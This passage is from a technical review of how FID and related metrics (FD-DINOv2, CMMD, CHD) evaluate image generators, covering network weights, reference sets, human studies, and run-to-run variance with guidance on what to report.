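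| Network copy | FID, FFHQ faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| Original TensorFlow weights | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| PyTorch's own weights | 3.69 | 6.64 |

Switching copies of the network lowers FID by 1.61 on both datasets, which is a 30% drop on one and a 20% drop on the other. The equal drops may be a coincidence, and two datasets are too few to justify subtracting 1.61 from other scores. Barratt and Sharma found that the Inception Score also changes with the copy of the network.

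PyTorch implementations can closely reproduce the original program's FID scores if they use the same network weights. According to pytorch-fid's release note *FID Inception weights*, the original program uses weights from December 2015, while PyTorch's built-in model uses weights from March 2016. pytorch-fid supplies the 2015 weights in PyTorch's format. Its scores for images of LSUN scenes differed from the original program's by 0.08, or 0.09%, which its developers attribute to resizing and other software details. torch-fidelity also copies TensorFlow's resizing function, and in tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, its FID matched the reference program's to about one part in a million.

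A researcher can use PyTorch and still get a comparable score as long as the program loads the 2015 weights. Readers can't tell from "we computed FID in PyTorch" alone which of two quite different scores a paper reports.

### The reference photos

Researchers also have to choose which real photos to compare generated images with. For ImageNet generators, *Back to Basics* (2026), the JiT paper, describes using the training set as common practice. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) compares its generated images with all 1,281,167 training photos. To measure how well its compressor reconstructs photos, it uses the 50,000 validation photos instead. Both scores are a kind of FID, but they aren't comparable with each other.

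The training and validation photos are not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for the validation photos against the training set, while Vashist and colleagues got 0.76 and 0.85 for random samples of 50,000 training photos against the same set. The samples are equally large, so sampling bias should explain little of the gap. Different software may explain some of it, but the rest would be a real difference between the sets. A generator that had memorised the training photos could then get a better FID than new photos from a camera. Using validation photos as the reference would remove that advantage, but the statistics would be noisier because there are far fewer validation photos.

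Cropping is another choice, because ImageNet photos have many shapes while generators usually produce squares. OpenAI's *Downloading datasets*, the instructions for its ADM diffusion models, crops each photo to its central square and then shrinks it. A photo of 500 × 375 pixels loses a quarter of its area, all from the sides. Squeezing the whole photo into a square would keep the sides but make every object narrower. If the training images were prepared one way and the reference images the other, a generator would be penalized for faithfully reproducing its training images.

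Most researchers avoid these steps by downloading a file with the precomputed mean and covariance, which saves them from processing 138 gigabytes of training photos. Everyone who uses the file gets the same crop, resizing, network copy and selection of photos. This makes scores more consistent, as long as the generated images go through matching steps.

Reference statistics can require careful preparation. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) takes its statistics from the code repositories of three earlier projects. Two of the older models it builds on had no statistics file, so the researchers rebuilt those reference sets image by image with another project's preparation code. For two face datasets, they limited the reference to the photos used for training.

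### ImageNet evaluation suites and balanced classes

OpenAI's ADM suite and torch-fidelity are both common programs for evaluating ImageNet generators. *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (2026) used both to score the same snapshots of one generator, taken from 80 to 600 passes through the training data. torch-fidelity's scores were always lower, but only by 0.02 to 0.06, and both programs showed the same progress over training.

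An offset of this size is small compared with the 1.61 from the wrong weights, but it is as large as some reported improvements. In the same paper, the proposed method lowers JiT's FID from 2.37 to 2.33. That comparison is fair because both scores come from the same evaluation setting. If one score came from each program, the apparent gain could double or disappear.

Scores also depend on whether researchers balance the 50,000 generated images across the classes or pick the classes at random. Balancing removes random variation in each class's share of the images, which lowers FID. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) puts the reduction at about 0.1 and notes that many papers don't state which method they used.

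*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) re-evaluated several generators and found that balancing the classes of the generated images improved every generator's FID, even though the training set itself isn't perfectly balanced, with 732 to 1,300 photos per class. In *AlphaFlow* (2025), balancing lowered FID by up to 10% but hardly changed the distances in DINO and CLIP features. This fits the close link between Inception features and ImageNet classes, which should make FID the most sensitive of these distances to errors in the class shares.

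*Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) points out that an advantage of 0.1 becomes a larger share of the score as scores fall. Most generators that build images from a fixed vocabulary of visual pieces use balanced classes, so the paper reports balanced results to compare its model with them.

### When the ranking changes

Copying scores between papers is the greatest risk to rankings. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn that researchers often have to do this because they can't rerun a competitor's model. Suppose a new face generator has an FID of 4.5 with the original weights. It beats StyleGAN2, which scores 5.30 with the same weights, but a researcher who copied StyleGAN2's score of 3.69 from a paper that used PyTorch's weights would conclude that the new generator was worse. Resizing images differently in the two papers, or compressing them as JPEGs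 in only one, could also reverse the ranking.

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* uses two evaluation programs but avoids this problem by comparing guidance methods only within the same model, with the same program and, where possible, the same starting noise.

If the same program processes every generator's images, most of the shift in FID is common to all of them. When a mismatch adds $\delta$ to the generated features, the FID difference between generators 1 and 2 changes by $2\,(m_1 - m_2)\cdot\delta$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their mean features before the shift. The term $\|\delta\|^2$ appears in both scores and cancels. The generators' order can still change if their scores are close and their images differ in a property that the processing alters, such as the sharpness of fine detail.

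Parmar and colleagues found in two experiments that the choice of resizing function could change which model looked best. One experiment compared snapshots of a model that turns horses into zebras, and the other compared StyleGAN2 versions trained on 2,000 faces with different kinds of data augmentation (random changes to the training photos). The faces were only 256 pixels wide and were enlarged for the evaluation, so the change in ranking there may come from the different filters rather than aliasing. The experiments show that reversals happen in ordinary work, but two cases are too few to show how often.

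Changing the network copy for all generators at once seems less likely to alter their ranking. Lucic and colleagues earlier found that FID rankings stayed about the same with a different network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think this holds only between classifiers trained on ImageNet, because their tests with CLIP features gave different rankings.

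## Replacing the Inception network with another feature extractor

A researcher can keep the Fréchet formula and change only the network that turns images into features. An early experiment suggested that this hardly affects rankings. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) scored GANs trained on CelebA portraits twice, once with Inception features and once with features from VGG, an older image classifier. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.9, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

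Their comparison included GANs with FIDs as high as 200. Most pairs of models in such a wide range differ obviously in quality, so two metrics can rank most pairs the same way and still rank the few best models differently. VGG, like Inception, was trained to classify ImageNet photos, so it may share Inception's weaknesses. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got different rankings with CLIP features, which also suggests this.

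In 2018, *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* argued that ImageNet features lack the fine-grained information needed to judge other kinds of images, such as faces or bedrooms. In *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation* (2021), Morozov, Voynov and Babenko proposed self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. They found that these networks ranked recent GANs more reasonably than classifiers, whose rankings could often mislead. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) adds that FID often needs fewer images with self-supervised features.

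### What training teaches a network to notice

A classifier only needs to keep the information that separates its classes. Other training tasks require different information. SwAV is given several altered copies of each photo, such as different crops, and learns to assign them to the same cluster. DINOv2 learns to predict the features of one view of a photo from those of another. CLIP learns which caption belongs to which image. MAE (masked autoencoder) is given a photo with some patches hidden and learns to fill them in.

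The training task also determines what a network can ignore. If a network is trained to give the same features to two copies of a photo that differ in colour and sharpness, it learns to disregard colour and sharpness. Captions rarely describe the texture of a wall, so training CLIP on them does little to make it encode texture. MAE has to reproduce missing pixels, so it can't ignore texture.

Stein and colleagues drew their maps of influential image regions for all these networks. The table summarises their impressions.

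| Network | Training images | Regions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, with class labels | an object that fits the predicted class |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | much the same regions as for classifiers |
| CLIP | images with captions | a few main objects, such as eyes, lips or beds |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | the main objects and the overall layout |
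| MAE | ImageNet, no labels | textures and shapes across the whole image |

These are judgements by eye, but another of their tests supports the general idea. In an existing dataset, people had chosen which of two distorted image patches looked closer to the original. SimCLR, which trains on heavily altered copies of photos, matched these choices least often, while MAE and data2vec, which learn by filling in what is hidden, matched them most often.

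### A test with 41 generators and 1,036 people

Stein and colleagues collected 100,000 images from each of 41 generators to find out which features match human judgement. The generators included GANs, diffusion models and several other types. Thirteen were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ faces and eight on LSUN bedrooms.

At least 25 people judged each generator. Each participant practised on 40 images and then labelled as real or fake 200 more, half of which were real. They had unlimited time for each image and saw the correct answer after each response. The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that people labelled wrongly. At 50%, people can't tell the generated images from real ones.

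Some generators with almost the same FID had very different error rates:

| Images | Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 2.80 | 79 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | ADM (diffusion) | 2.20 | 60 | 38.7% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | 2.23 | 636 | 14.2% |
| Faces | InsGen (GAN) | 3.46 | 436 | 25.5% |
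| Faces | Projected GAN | 3.46 | 592 | 12.0% |

On ImageNet, the six diffusion models fooled people most often, yet FID ranked them 1st, 4th, 5th, 6th, 10th and 11th. Diffusion models also fooled people most often on CIFAR-10 and bedroom images. The study's only diffusion model for faces did about as well as the GANs. Stein and colleagues conclude that FID treats diffusion models unfairly.

Their published scores also show how closely each metric's ranking of the generators matches people's ranking. In the next table, 1 means the two rankings are the same, and a negative value means the metric tends to reverse people's order.

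| Images | Generators | Rank correlation, FID | Rank correlation, FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

DINOv2 is much better than Inception on ImageNet and bedrooms, but no better on faces. Results on CIFAR-10 don't distinguish the two, probably because the generators tested on it differ so much in quality, with FIDs from 1.8 to 48.

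The wide range of quality may also explain why Yang and colleagues (2023) found that FID ranked ImageNet generators almost the same way people did. Stein and colleagues offer another explanation, that Yang's raters had no practice and didn't know the training photos, so "photo-realistic" could mean different things to different people.

Among the other networks, MAE and a large version of CLIP also gave scores that matched human judgments much better than Inception's did. SwAV and a small version of CLIP did relatively poorly. SwAV trains without labels, so training without labels is not enough to ensure a good match. Changing the distance formula made little difference, because the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to an unlimited number of images and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically within each network's features.

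### Is FID unfair to diffusion models?

Some of the apparent unfairness comes from Projected GAN, Diffusion-Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL, which all trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier.

Excluding the two projected GANs raises FID's rank correlation with human judgments on bedrooms from −0.17 to 0.54. On ImageNet, excluding StyleGAN-XL and a version of DiT-XL/2 that deliberately trades variety for realism raises it from −0.15 to 0.43. FD-DINOv2's correlations on the remaining generators are still much higher, at 0.94 for bedrooms and 0.87 for ImageNet.

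GANs trained without such help can also get a better FID than more realistic diffusion models. On ImageNet, BigGAN's FID is 7.9 and ADM's is 11.8, but people mislabelled 15.8% of images in BigGAN's test and 26.6% in ADM's. On bedrooms, the original StyleGAN has a better FID than the diffusion model iDDPM, 2.65 against 4.54, but people mislabelled fewer images in its test, 21.7% against 29.7%. The bias therefore seems real, but the study's choice of GANs makes it look larger.

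### Realism without variety

The human error rate measures only the realism of single images, so a generator whose images vary too little could have a high error rate and still be correctly given a poor FID. Stein and colleagues checked for this possibility with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. They computed it from DINOv2 features for each ImageNet class and averaged the results.

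They included DiT-XL/2 with both ordinary and strong guidance:

| Images | Distinct images per class | Human error rate | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training photos | 15.9 | – | – | – |
| DiT-XL/2, ordinary guidance | 14.2 | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | 5.6 | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99 |

Strong guidance removed 60% of the variety within classes. FID rose sixfold, but FD-DINOv2 rose by only a quarter and still ranked the strongly guided model second of the eleven. The researchers acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 emphasises realism more than variety. This emphasis helps it in a comparison with the human error rate, which does not measure variety. FD-DINOv2 alone is therefore not a reliable test for missing variety.

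However, differences in variety don't explain most of the disagreement between FID and human judgments. For example, GigaGAN has a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although its variety is further from that of real photos.

Variety could explain some of the disagreement between people and DINOv2 on faces. StyleGAN2-ADA fooled people more often than StyleGAN-XL (error rates of 21.5% and 16.0%), but its FD-DINOv2 was twice as high (515 against 240). Its recall in DINOv2 features was 0.06, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN-XL, so its faces may cover much less of the range of real faces. The evidence is weak because recall also depends on how realistic the images are.

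Stein and colleagues tested two other explanations for the mismatch between FID and human judgments. One was that participants mistook unusual real photos for fakes, which would penalize generators with more variety. The researchers found no such tendency for ImageNet or face images. A weak tendency for bedroom images disappeared when they removed the 6% of real images that people most often called fake. Some of those images were computer-generated scenes.

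The generators that score well with DINOv2 features might also have copied their training photos. The researchers found copies on CIFAR-10 but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Fréchet distances are not designed to detect such copying, whichever network supplies the features.

### Using FD-DINOv2

Stein and colleagues recommend the large version of DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) because its results agree with human judgments and it captures both objects and layout. It processed 50,000 images in about 15 minutes on one older graphics card, versus 85 minutes for the largest version. A smaller version, ViT-B/14, gave similar results in about 4 minutes, so they suggest using it during development.

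FD-DINOv2 also seems less sensitive to sample size than FID. In a test with DiT-XL/2, it had the same relative error with 20,000 images as FID had with 50,000. The researchers still use 50,000 for consistency. FD-DINOv2 and FID values aren't directly comparable. Real ImageNet validation photos have an FD-DINOv2 of 21 but an FID below 2.

### CMMD and text-to-image generators

Text-to-image generators have to produce images of far more than the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Jayasumana and colleagues designed CMMD, a kernel distance on CLIP features, for these generators. They tested it on Muse, which refines an image in steps, by comparing the full model with a version that stops early.

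For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters saw one image from each version and chose the one that looked better. Both versions started from the same random seed, which kept the content similar. Lower is better for all the metrics:

| Measure | Full model | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| FID∞ | 20.16 | 17.19 |
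| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |

People clearly preferred the full model, but all three Inception-based metrics gave the shortened one better scores. Extrapolating to unlimited images didn't correct this, so sampling bias doesn't explain the result. KID also scored the shortened model better, even though it doesn't fit Gaussians, which suggests that the problem comes from the features rather than the formula.

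However, the raters chose the better-looking image, while FID measured how closely a set of images resembled 30,000 COCO photos. More refined images can look better and still be less like COCO, as Lee and Kim found for Stable Diffusion. The metrics were also calculated on images generated from COCO captions, while the raters saw images generated from other prompts. The raters judged many images, but they compared only two versions of one generator.

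An experiment with damaged images is harder to explain this way. The researchers used VQGAN to turn each image into a grid of codes, replaced some of the codes at random, and converted the result back into an image. Replacing 20% of the codes visibly damaged Muse's images, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly got worse, rising from 0.721 to 1.190.

They then damaged the COCO photos themselves and compared them with the undamaged originals. FID again improved over the first few levels of damage. The photos showed the same scenes as the reference set, so a mismatch in subject or composition can't explain the improvement. FID does worsen, as it should, with simple damage such as blur and noise, but this test shows it can miss more complex errors.

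CMMD and FID also gave conflicting results for unfinished images. Over Muse's eight refinement steps, the images improved and CMMD fell, but FID rose. Over the last five of Stable Diffusion's 100 steps, CMMD improved steadily, while FID got worse in the final two. Both metrics improved earlier in the process, when the images still contained obvious noise.

### What CMMD measures

CMMD uses the same unbiased estimator as KID, but with a Gaussian kernel:

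$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

Jayasumana and colleagues multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. In theory, this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, but in practice its sensitivity depends on how large the distances between features are compared with $\sigma$.

Programs normally scale CLIP features to length 1, and CMMD's small scores suggest that it does so too. Two lists of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the exponent always lies between 0 and −0.02. In that range the exponential is almost a straight line:

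$$k(a,b) \approx 1 - \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{200}$$

If you put this line into the definition of the distance, the variances cancel and leave

$$\mathrm{CMMD} \approx 10\,\|m_r-m_g\|^2$$

With features of length 1, CMMD mostly compares the average CLIP features of two sets. It would barely change if a generator's images had too little variety but the same average features, whereas FID also compares the covariances.

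This would also explain two of CMMD's reported strengths. Estimating an average takes far fewer images than estimating a covariance matrix, and Jayasumana and colleagues found that CMMD gave consistent scores even for small sets, while FID needed more than 20,000 images. They also found that the choice of $\sigma$ hardly affected the trends, as expected if changing $\sigma$ mainly rescales the score.

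### Faces seen for a third of a second

FID can still track realism well within a single training run. *Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026) trained one face GAN and saved 24 snapshots with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. Twenty participants saw 30 faces from each snapshot, mixed with 720 real photos. They saw each image for 350 milliseconds, then decided whether it was real.

Participants were more likely to accept faces as real when they came from snapshots with a lower FID. In the fitted model, each extra point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. People also took longer to reject faces from these snapshots, which suggests that they were less sure. But agreement between participants was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement.

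The researchers looked at faces whose ratings didn't match their snapshot's FID and noticed glasses and skin texture. Badly drawn glasses made a face from a good snapshot look fake, and well-drawn glasses could make one from a worse snapshot look real. They concluded that FID systematically fails to capture such local details.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study assigned every face the FID of its whole snapshot, so even a perfect metric for sets of images would have given a snapshot's best and worst faces the same score. To show that FID misses details people notice, the researchers could compare two sets of faces that differ only in how well the glasses are drawn, and check whether FID changes as much as people's ratings. The study also used only one GAN, so it can't show whether FID ranks different generators correctly.

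### Medical images

Stein and colleagues tested only everyday images, so it remains open whether DINOv2 suits medical ones. The evidence so far doesn't favour a network trained on medical images. Woodland and colleagues (2024) compared features learned from ImageNet with features learned from RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ImageNet features agreed better with human judgements of realism.

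Wu and colleagues asked whether a good score predicts that generated images will be useful for training. They trained a classifier to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photos of the retina. Only 2,616 of their training photos showed the disease, so they added 75,921 generated ones. They repeated this with ten snapshots of a GAN, with FIDs from 176 down to 17, and tested the resulting classifiers on real photos.

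Snapshots with a better FID tended to produce worse classifiers. The reported rank correlation of 0.69 means that in 38 of the 45 pairs, the snapshot with the higher (worse) FID gave the better classifier. Switching to CLIP features didn't help, and neither did CMMD or a metric based on DINOv2. RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, did almost as badly, with a correlation of 0.64.

The researchers also tested two diffusion models, one for the same kind of photo and one for cross-sectional scans of the retina. None of the seven metrics significantly predicted performance. But each test had only seven versions of the model, and the reference set for the scans had only 50 real images, far too few for a reliable FID.

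These results concern the generated photos' usefulness, not their realism. After the researchers added these photos to the training set, about 97% of its glaucoma images were generated, but none of its images of healthy eyes were. A classifier could therefore partly learn to recognise generated images instead of the disease, and the effect of this shortcut might depend on how realistic the images are. Wu and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including too little variety and too few difficult cases, but don't claim to know the mechanism.

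Their finding fits Ravuri and Vinyals' results on ImageNet. If the images are meant as training data, the safest test is to train a model on them and measure its performance. Wu and colleagues recommend this as the main criterion, despite the computation it requires.

### Texture and sharpness

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, object to all networks trained for recognition, including CLIP and DINOv2. A good recognition network gives a photo of a cat similar features whether it is sharp or slightly blurred, but people judging image quality care about that difference. These networks also usually average over positions in the image, which can hide a small local flaw.

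Part of their argument uses information theory. If $q$ is the quality of an image $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is its list of features, then

$$I(q;x) \geq I(q;\phi(x))$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In words, features can't reveal more about quality than the image does. The inequality is correct, but it applies to every feature extractor and doesn't say how much information is lost. Jia and colleagues need experiments to show that recognition features lose more than others.

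The Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) replaces the Inception network with a model that converts each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Training the model to reconstruct images encourages it to preserve texture and sharpness. CHD compares how often each code and each pair of neighbouring codes appears in real and generated images.

They compared the metrics with human preferences in HPDv3, a large collection of such judgements, for nine generators and a set of real images:

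| Metric | Rank correlation with human preference |
|---|---|
| CLIP, Fréchet distance | 0.49 |
| CMMD | 0.53 |
| FID | 0.65 |
| DINOv2, Fréchet distance | 0.78 |
| CHD | 0.87 |

Both CLIP-based metrics did worse than FID here, unlike in the results for Muse. They placed Stable Diffusion 3 closer to the reference than the real images were, although people ranked it seventh of the ten. DINOv2 again did better than Inception.

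These differences are uncertain, because a rank correlation based on ten sets of images has a standard error of roughly 0.3. Human preference also covers more than realism, since people may prefer an image for its style or how well it matches the prompt. A distance to a set of reference images measures neither directly, so a low correlation in this test doesn't show that a metric is bad at judging realism.

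## How large a difference in FID must be to count

Two scores can differ by chance, whichever network supplies the features. Repeating an evaluation shows how large this random variation is but doesn't reveal the bias from small samples. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) found that a twentyfold change in sample size changed the average FID of brain scans by a factor of 2.52. Scores from different sample sizes therefore aren't comparable just because their error bars are small.

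Even with the sample size and software fixed, FID varies for two reasons. A generator makes images from random noise, so a second set of images from it gets a slightly different FID. Training is also random, so a second run with the same design, data and settings produces a different generator. Error bars in papers usually cover only the first source of variation.

### Training the same recipe 25 times

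Dufour and colleagues measured how much FID varies between training runs and between sets of images generated by the same trained model. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a small version of the diffusion model SiT, on ImageNet with the same recipe, then generated ten sets of 50,000 images with each copy, without guidance. The 250 FID scores averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

The standard deviation of FID was 0.14 between image sets from one model and 0.44 between the averages of the 25 models. For one score from one training run, the combined standard deviation is about $\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.14^2} = 0.46$, or 1.3% of the mean. Averaging ten image sets per model reduces the standard deviation due to sampling to 0.04 but doesn't change the standard deviation due to training.

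The variation between training runs comes from differences between the models rather than from measurement error. FID and FD-DINOv2 ranked the 25 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so some runs do seem to have produced better models. The error bar therefore only needs to account for sampling when researchers claim that one trained model beats another. If they claim that a new method beats an old one, they also need to know how much each method's results vary between training runs.

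*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) provides an example of the first kind, estimating error bars by redrawing 49,000 generated and 49,000 training images ten times. These error bars are suitable for comparing guidance settings on one model, but they can't show whether the same setting would still do best after retraining.

### Why training runs differ

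A SiT training run involves three random choices: the initial weights, the order of the training photos, and the noise added to the photos at each step, which the model learns to remove. Dufour and colleagues varied one of these at a time, with 24 or 25 runs per test.

| What varies between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |
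| Noise | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the photos | 0.221 | 51% |

If the three sources acted independently, their squared standard deviations would add up to the square of the full standard deviation. The sum is 29% larger than that, so the effects overlap. The ranking of the sources is also uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has an error of about 14%. In another test, noise and photo order varied together, and the spread was 59% of the full spread, less than for noise alone.

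Repeating a run with all three choices fixed doesn't reproduce the network exactly, because graphics processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Over 24 such repeats, the final weights typically differed by 5% to 6%, but the standard deviation of the average FIDs was only 0.047, compared with the 0.04 or so that sampling alone would produce.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by finding good initial weights and reusing them. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 choices of noise and photo order. The set with the lowest average FID had the lowest FID for only five of the 15 choices.

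### Larger models, tuned guidance and DINOv2

Larger models and longer training lower FID, but they don't reliably reduce its relative spread. The table shows four sizes of SiT after two million training steps, with 19 to 25 runs per size.

| Model | Average FID | Standard deviation between runs | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
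| SiT-XL | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

Over all sizes and checkpoints, the relative spread ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. A spread this large can make a training method look much faster than it is. The luckiest SiT-XL run reached the unluckiest run's final FID after about half the training. These two runs were the extremes of 25, however, and two randomly chosen runs would usually be much closer.

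Tuning guidance separately for each model and image set reduced the spread in FID. The program compared two guidance strengths within an interval, discarded the part beyond the worse one, and repeated this until the interval was very small, which took about 14 evaluations. For SiT-B/2, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4 and the relative spread from 1.26% to 0.67%. But the rankings of the 25 models with and without guidance had a correlation of only 0.73, and eight models moved by at least five places. A model chosen for its FID without guidance may therefore not be the best one with guidance.

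Switching to DINOv2 features doesn't remove the variation either. For the same 25 models without guidance, the relative spread was 0.86%, and retraining changed the score 4.8 times as much as resampling, compared with 3.2 times for FID. For SiT-XL, the median spread was almost the same with both networks, at 1.43% and 1.44%. Tuning guidance didn't reduce the spread of the DINOv2 distance, but the guidance strengths were chosen to minimise FID, so this doesn't show what tuning on DINOv2 features would do.

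### Comparing 2.10 with 2.05

Suppose an existing method has an FID of 2.10 and a new one has 2.05, a difference of 2.4%. Each score comes from one training run. If scores from single runs vary by 1.3%, the difference between two of them varies by

$$\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 1.8\%$$

The gap is therefore only 1.3 standard deviations. If both methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

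In their abstract, Dufour and colleagues advise treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, but a gap slightly above 1.3% is inconclusive too. They set the limit at 2% on their project page and require roughly 3% to 4% in their results section. The next table shows how often two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least a given amount if the variation follows a bell curve.

| Gap between two single runs | Standard deviations | Chance of a gap this large |
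|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.7 | 48% |
| 2.0% | 1.1 | 28% |
| 2.4% | 1.3 | 19% |
| 3.6% | 2.0 | 5% |

By the usual 5% standard, the strictest of the three thresholds is about right for single runs. More runs make smaller differences detectable. With $n$ runs of each method, the gap between the two averages needs to be about

$$\frac{3.6\%}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 2.1% for three runs and 1.1% for ten. The 2.4% gap would therefore count if each FID were an average of three runs.

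Dufour and colleagues also provide a formula for the error bar on one method's average FID. At an FID of 15, the formula gives an error bar of ±0.38 for a single run. They say 25 runs are needed to bring this below ±0.1, but their formula gives 15. Estimating the difference between two methods to within ±0.1 would take 29 runs of each.

Few laboratories can train a large model that many times. The paper's experiments used about 100,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Checking for consistent gains across model sizes takes less computation and also provides evidence, because small gains at several sizes are less likely to be luck than one gain of the same size.

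The 1.3% is also uncertain for leading generators. Dufour and colleagues tested only one family of models on one dataset, and the lowest average FID was 7.4. At an FID near 2, finite-sample bias may account for a large part of the score. If that part hardly varies between runs, the relative spread could be smaller than 1.3%. On the other hand, the StyleGAN2 face generator that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored at 5.30 varied by about 0.8% from sampling alone, twice as much as SiT-B/2. Researchers can estimate a threshold for their own model by retraining it a few times, perhaps at a smaller size.

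### Evidence for FID within one recipe

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise using FID to detect failed training, track a training run and compare small changes to one recipe. Their advice is based partly on practitioners' experience, while other experiments provide measurements.

Dufour and colleagues tried different learning rates, which set how much the network changes at each step. At the highest rate, three of ten SiT-S runs broke down and had FIDs above 300, a difference large enough to show clearly that they had failed without a statistical test.

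There is also good evidence that FID tracks large improvements. Dufour and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise with models whose FIDs ranged from 87.4 down to 13.5. As FID fell, textureless blobs turned into well-formed objects. With guidance, FIDs ranged from 11.3 to 3.55, and even the worst model produced clean, recognisable images, so differences in that range are harder to confirm by eye. The study of 24 face GAN snapshots described in the previous section supports FID at lower values, since people accepted more faces as real from snapshots with lower FIDs.

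*Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) reports six successive changes to the recipe for one diffusion model. FID fell from 8.00 to 7.24, 6.96, 3.75, 3.02, 2.71 and 2.56. Each score is the lowest of three evaluations of one trained model, so the experiment doesn't measure variation between training runs. If that variation is about 1.3%, the improvement at every step exceeds the 3.6% threshold, although the second, at 3.9%, does so only narrowly.

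Most of this improvement also appears when measured with DINOv2 features. Between the second and the last version, FID fell by 65% and FD-DINOv2 by 66%. Both metrics also fell when Karras and colleagues scaled the final design up from 280 million to 1.5 billion parameters, FID from 2.56 to 1.91 and FD-DINOv2 from 68.6 to 42.8.

But the best settings for a finished model depended on the metric. Diffusion models usually generate images with an average of the network's weights over the last part of training. At the guidance strength that gave the best FID, 1.4, the best averaging length was 2% of the training run by FID and 14% by FD-DINOv2, and each length scored badly on the other metric. The best guidance strength by FD-DINOv2 was higher, at 1.9. After a brief look at the images, the researchers thought that FD-DINOv2 gave better scores to those with better overall coherence.

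Guidance and weight averaging are exceptions to the claim that FID can be trusted for adjusting one model's settings. They can improve one aspect of the images at the expense of another, and the best setting then depends on which aspects the metric weights most heavily. A better design, by contrast, may improve many aspects at once, so it can score better under different networks. Researchers should check guidance and averaging settings with a second network or human judges.

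In the learning rate experiment, the highest rate gave the best FID without guidance for every model size, although some runs broke down at that rate. With tuned guidance, a rate about half as high gave the best FID. Comparing settings under the conditions in which the model will be used avoids choosing a poor one for this reason.

### What to report with an FID

Readers can judge a gap between two FIDs only if both papers state:

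- the number of generated and real images;
- the reference photos and how the researchers cropped them, or the exact statistics file;
- the evaluation program and its version, the copy of Inception-v3, the resizing filter and the image format, most of which clean-fid standardises;
- whether the generated images are balanced across classes or the classes are random;
- the number of sampling steps, the guidance strength and the averaging of weights, along with the metric used to choose them;
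- any pretrained networks used in training, ideally with a distance computed in another network's features;
- the number of training runs, and the number of image sets from each;
- whether the score is an average, the lowest of several or the only one;
- the standard deviation, and whether it covers retraining or only resampling.

Karras and colleagues put several of these details into one table caption. They compare 50,000 random images with the entire training set, use no guidance, and report the lowest of three evaluations of the same model.

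Reporting the lowest of several scores makes little difference when only the generated images change. With a sampling variation of 0.4%, the lowest of three scores is on average about 0.3% below the mean. Choosing the best of several training runs has a larger effect. If runs vary by 1.3%, the best of ten is on average 2% below the mean, so a paper that reports only its best run could show a 2% improvement over an equally good method trained only once.
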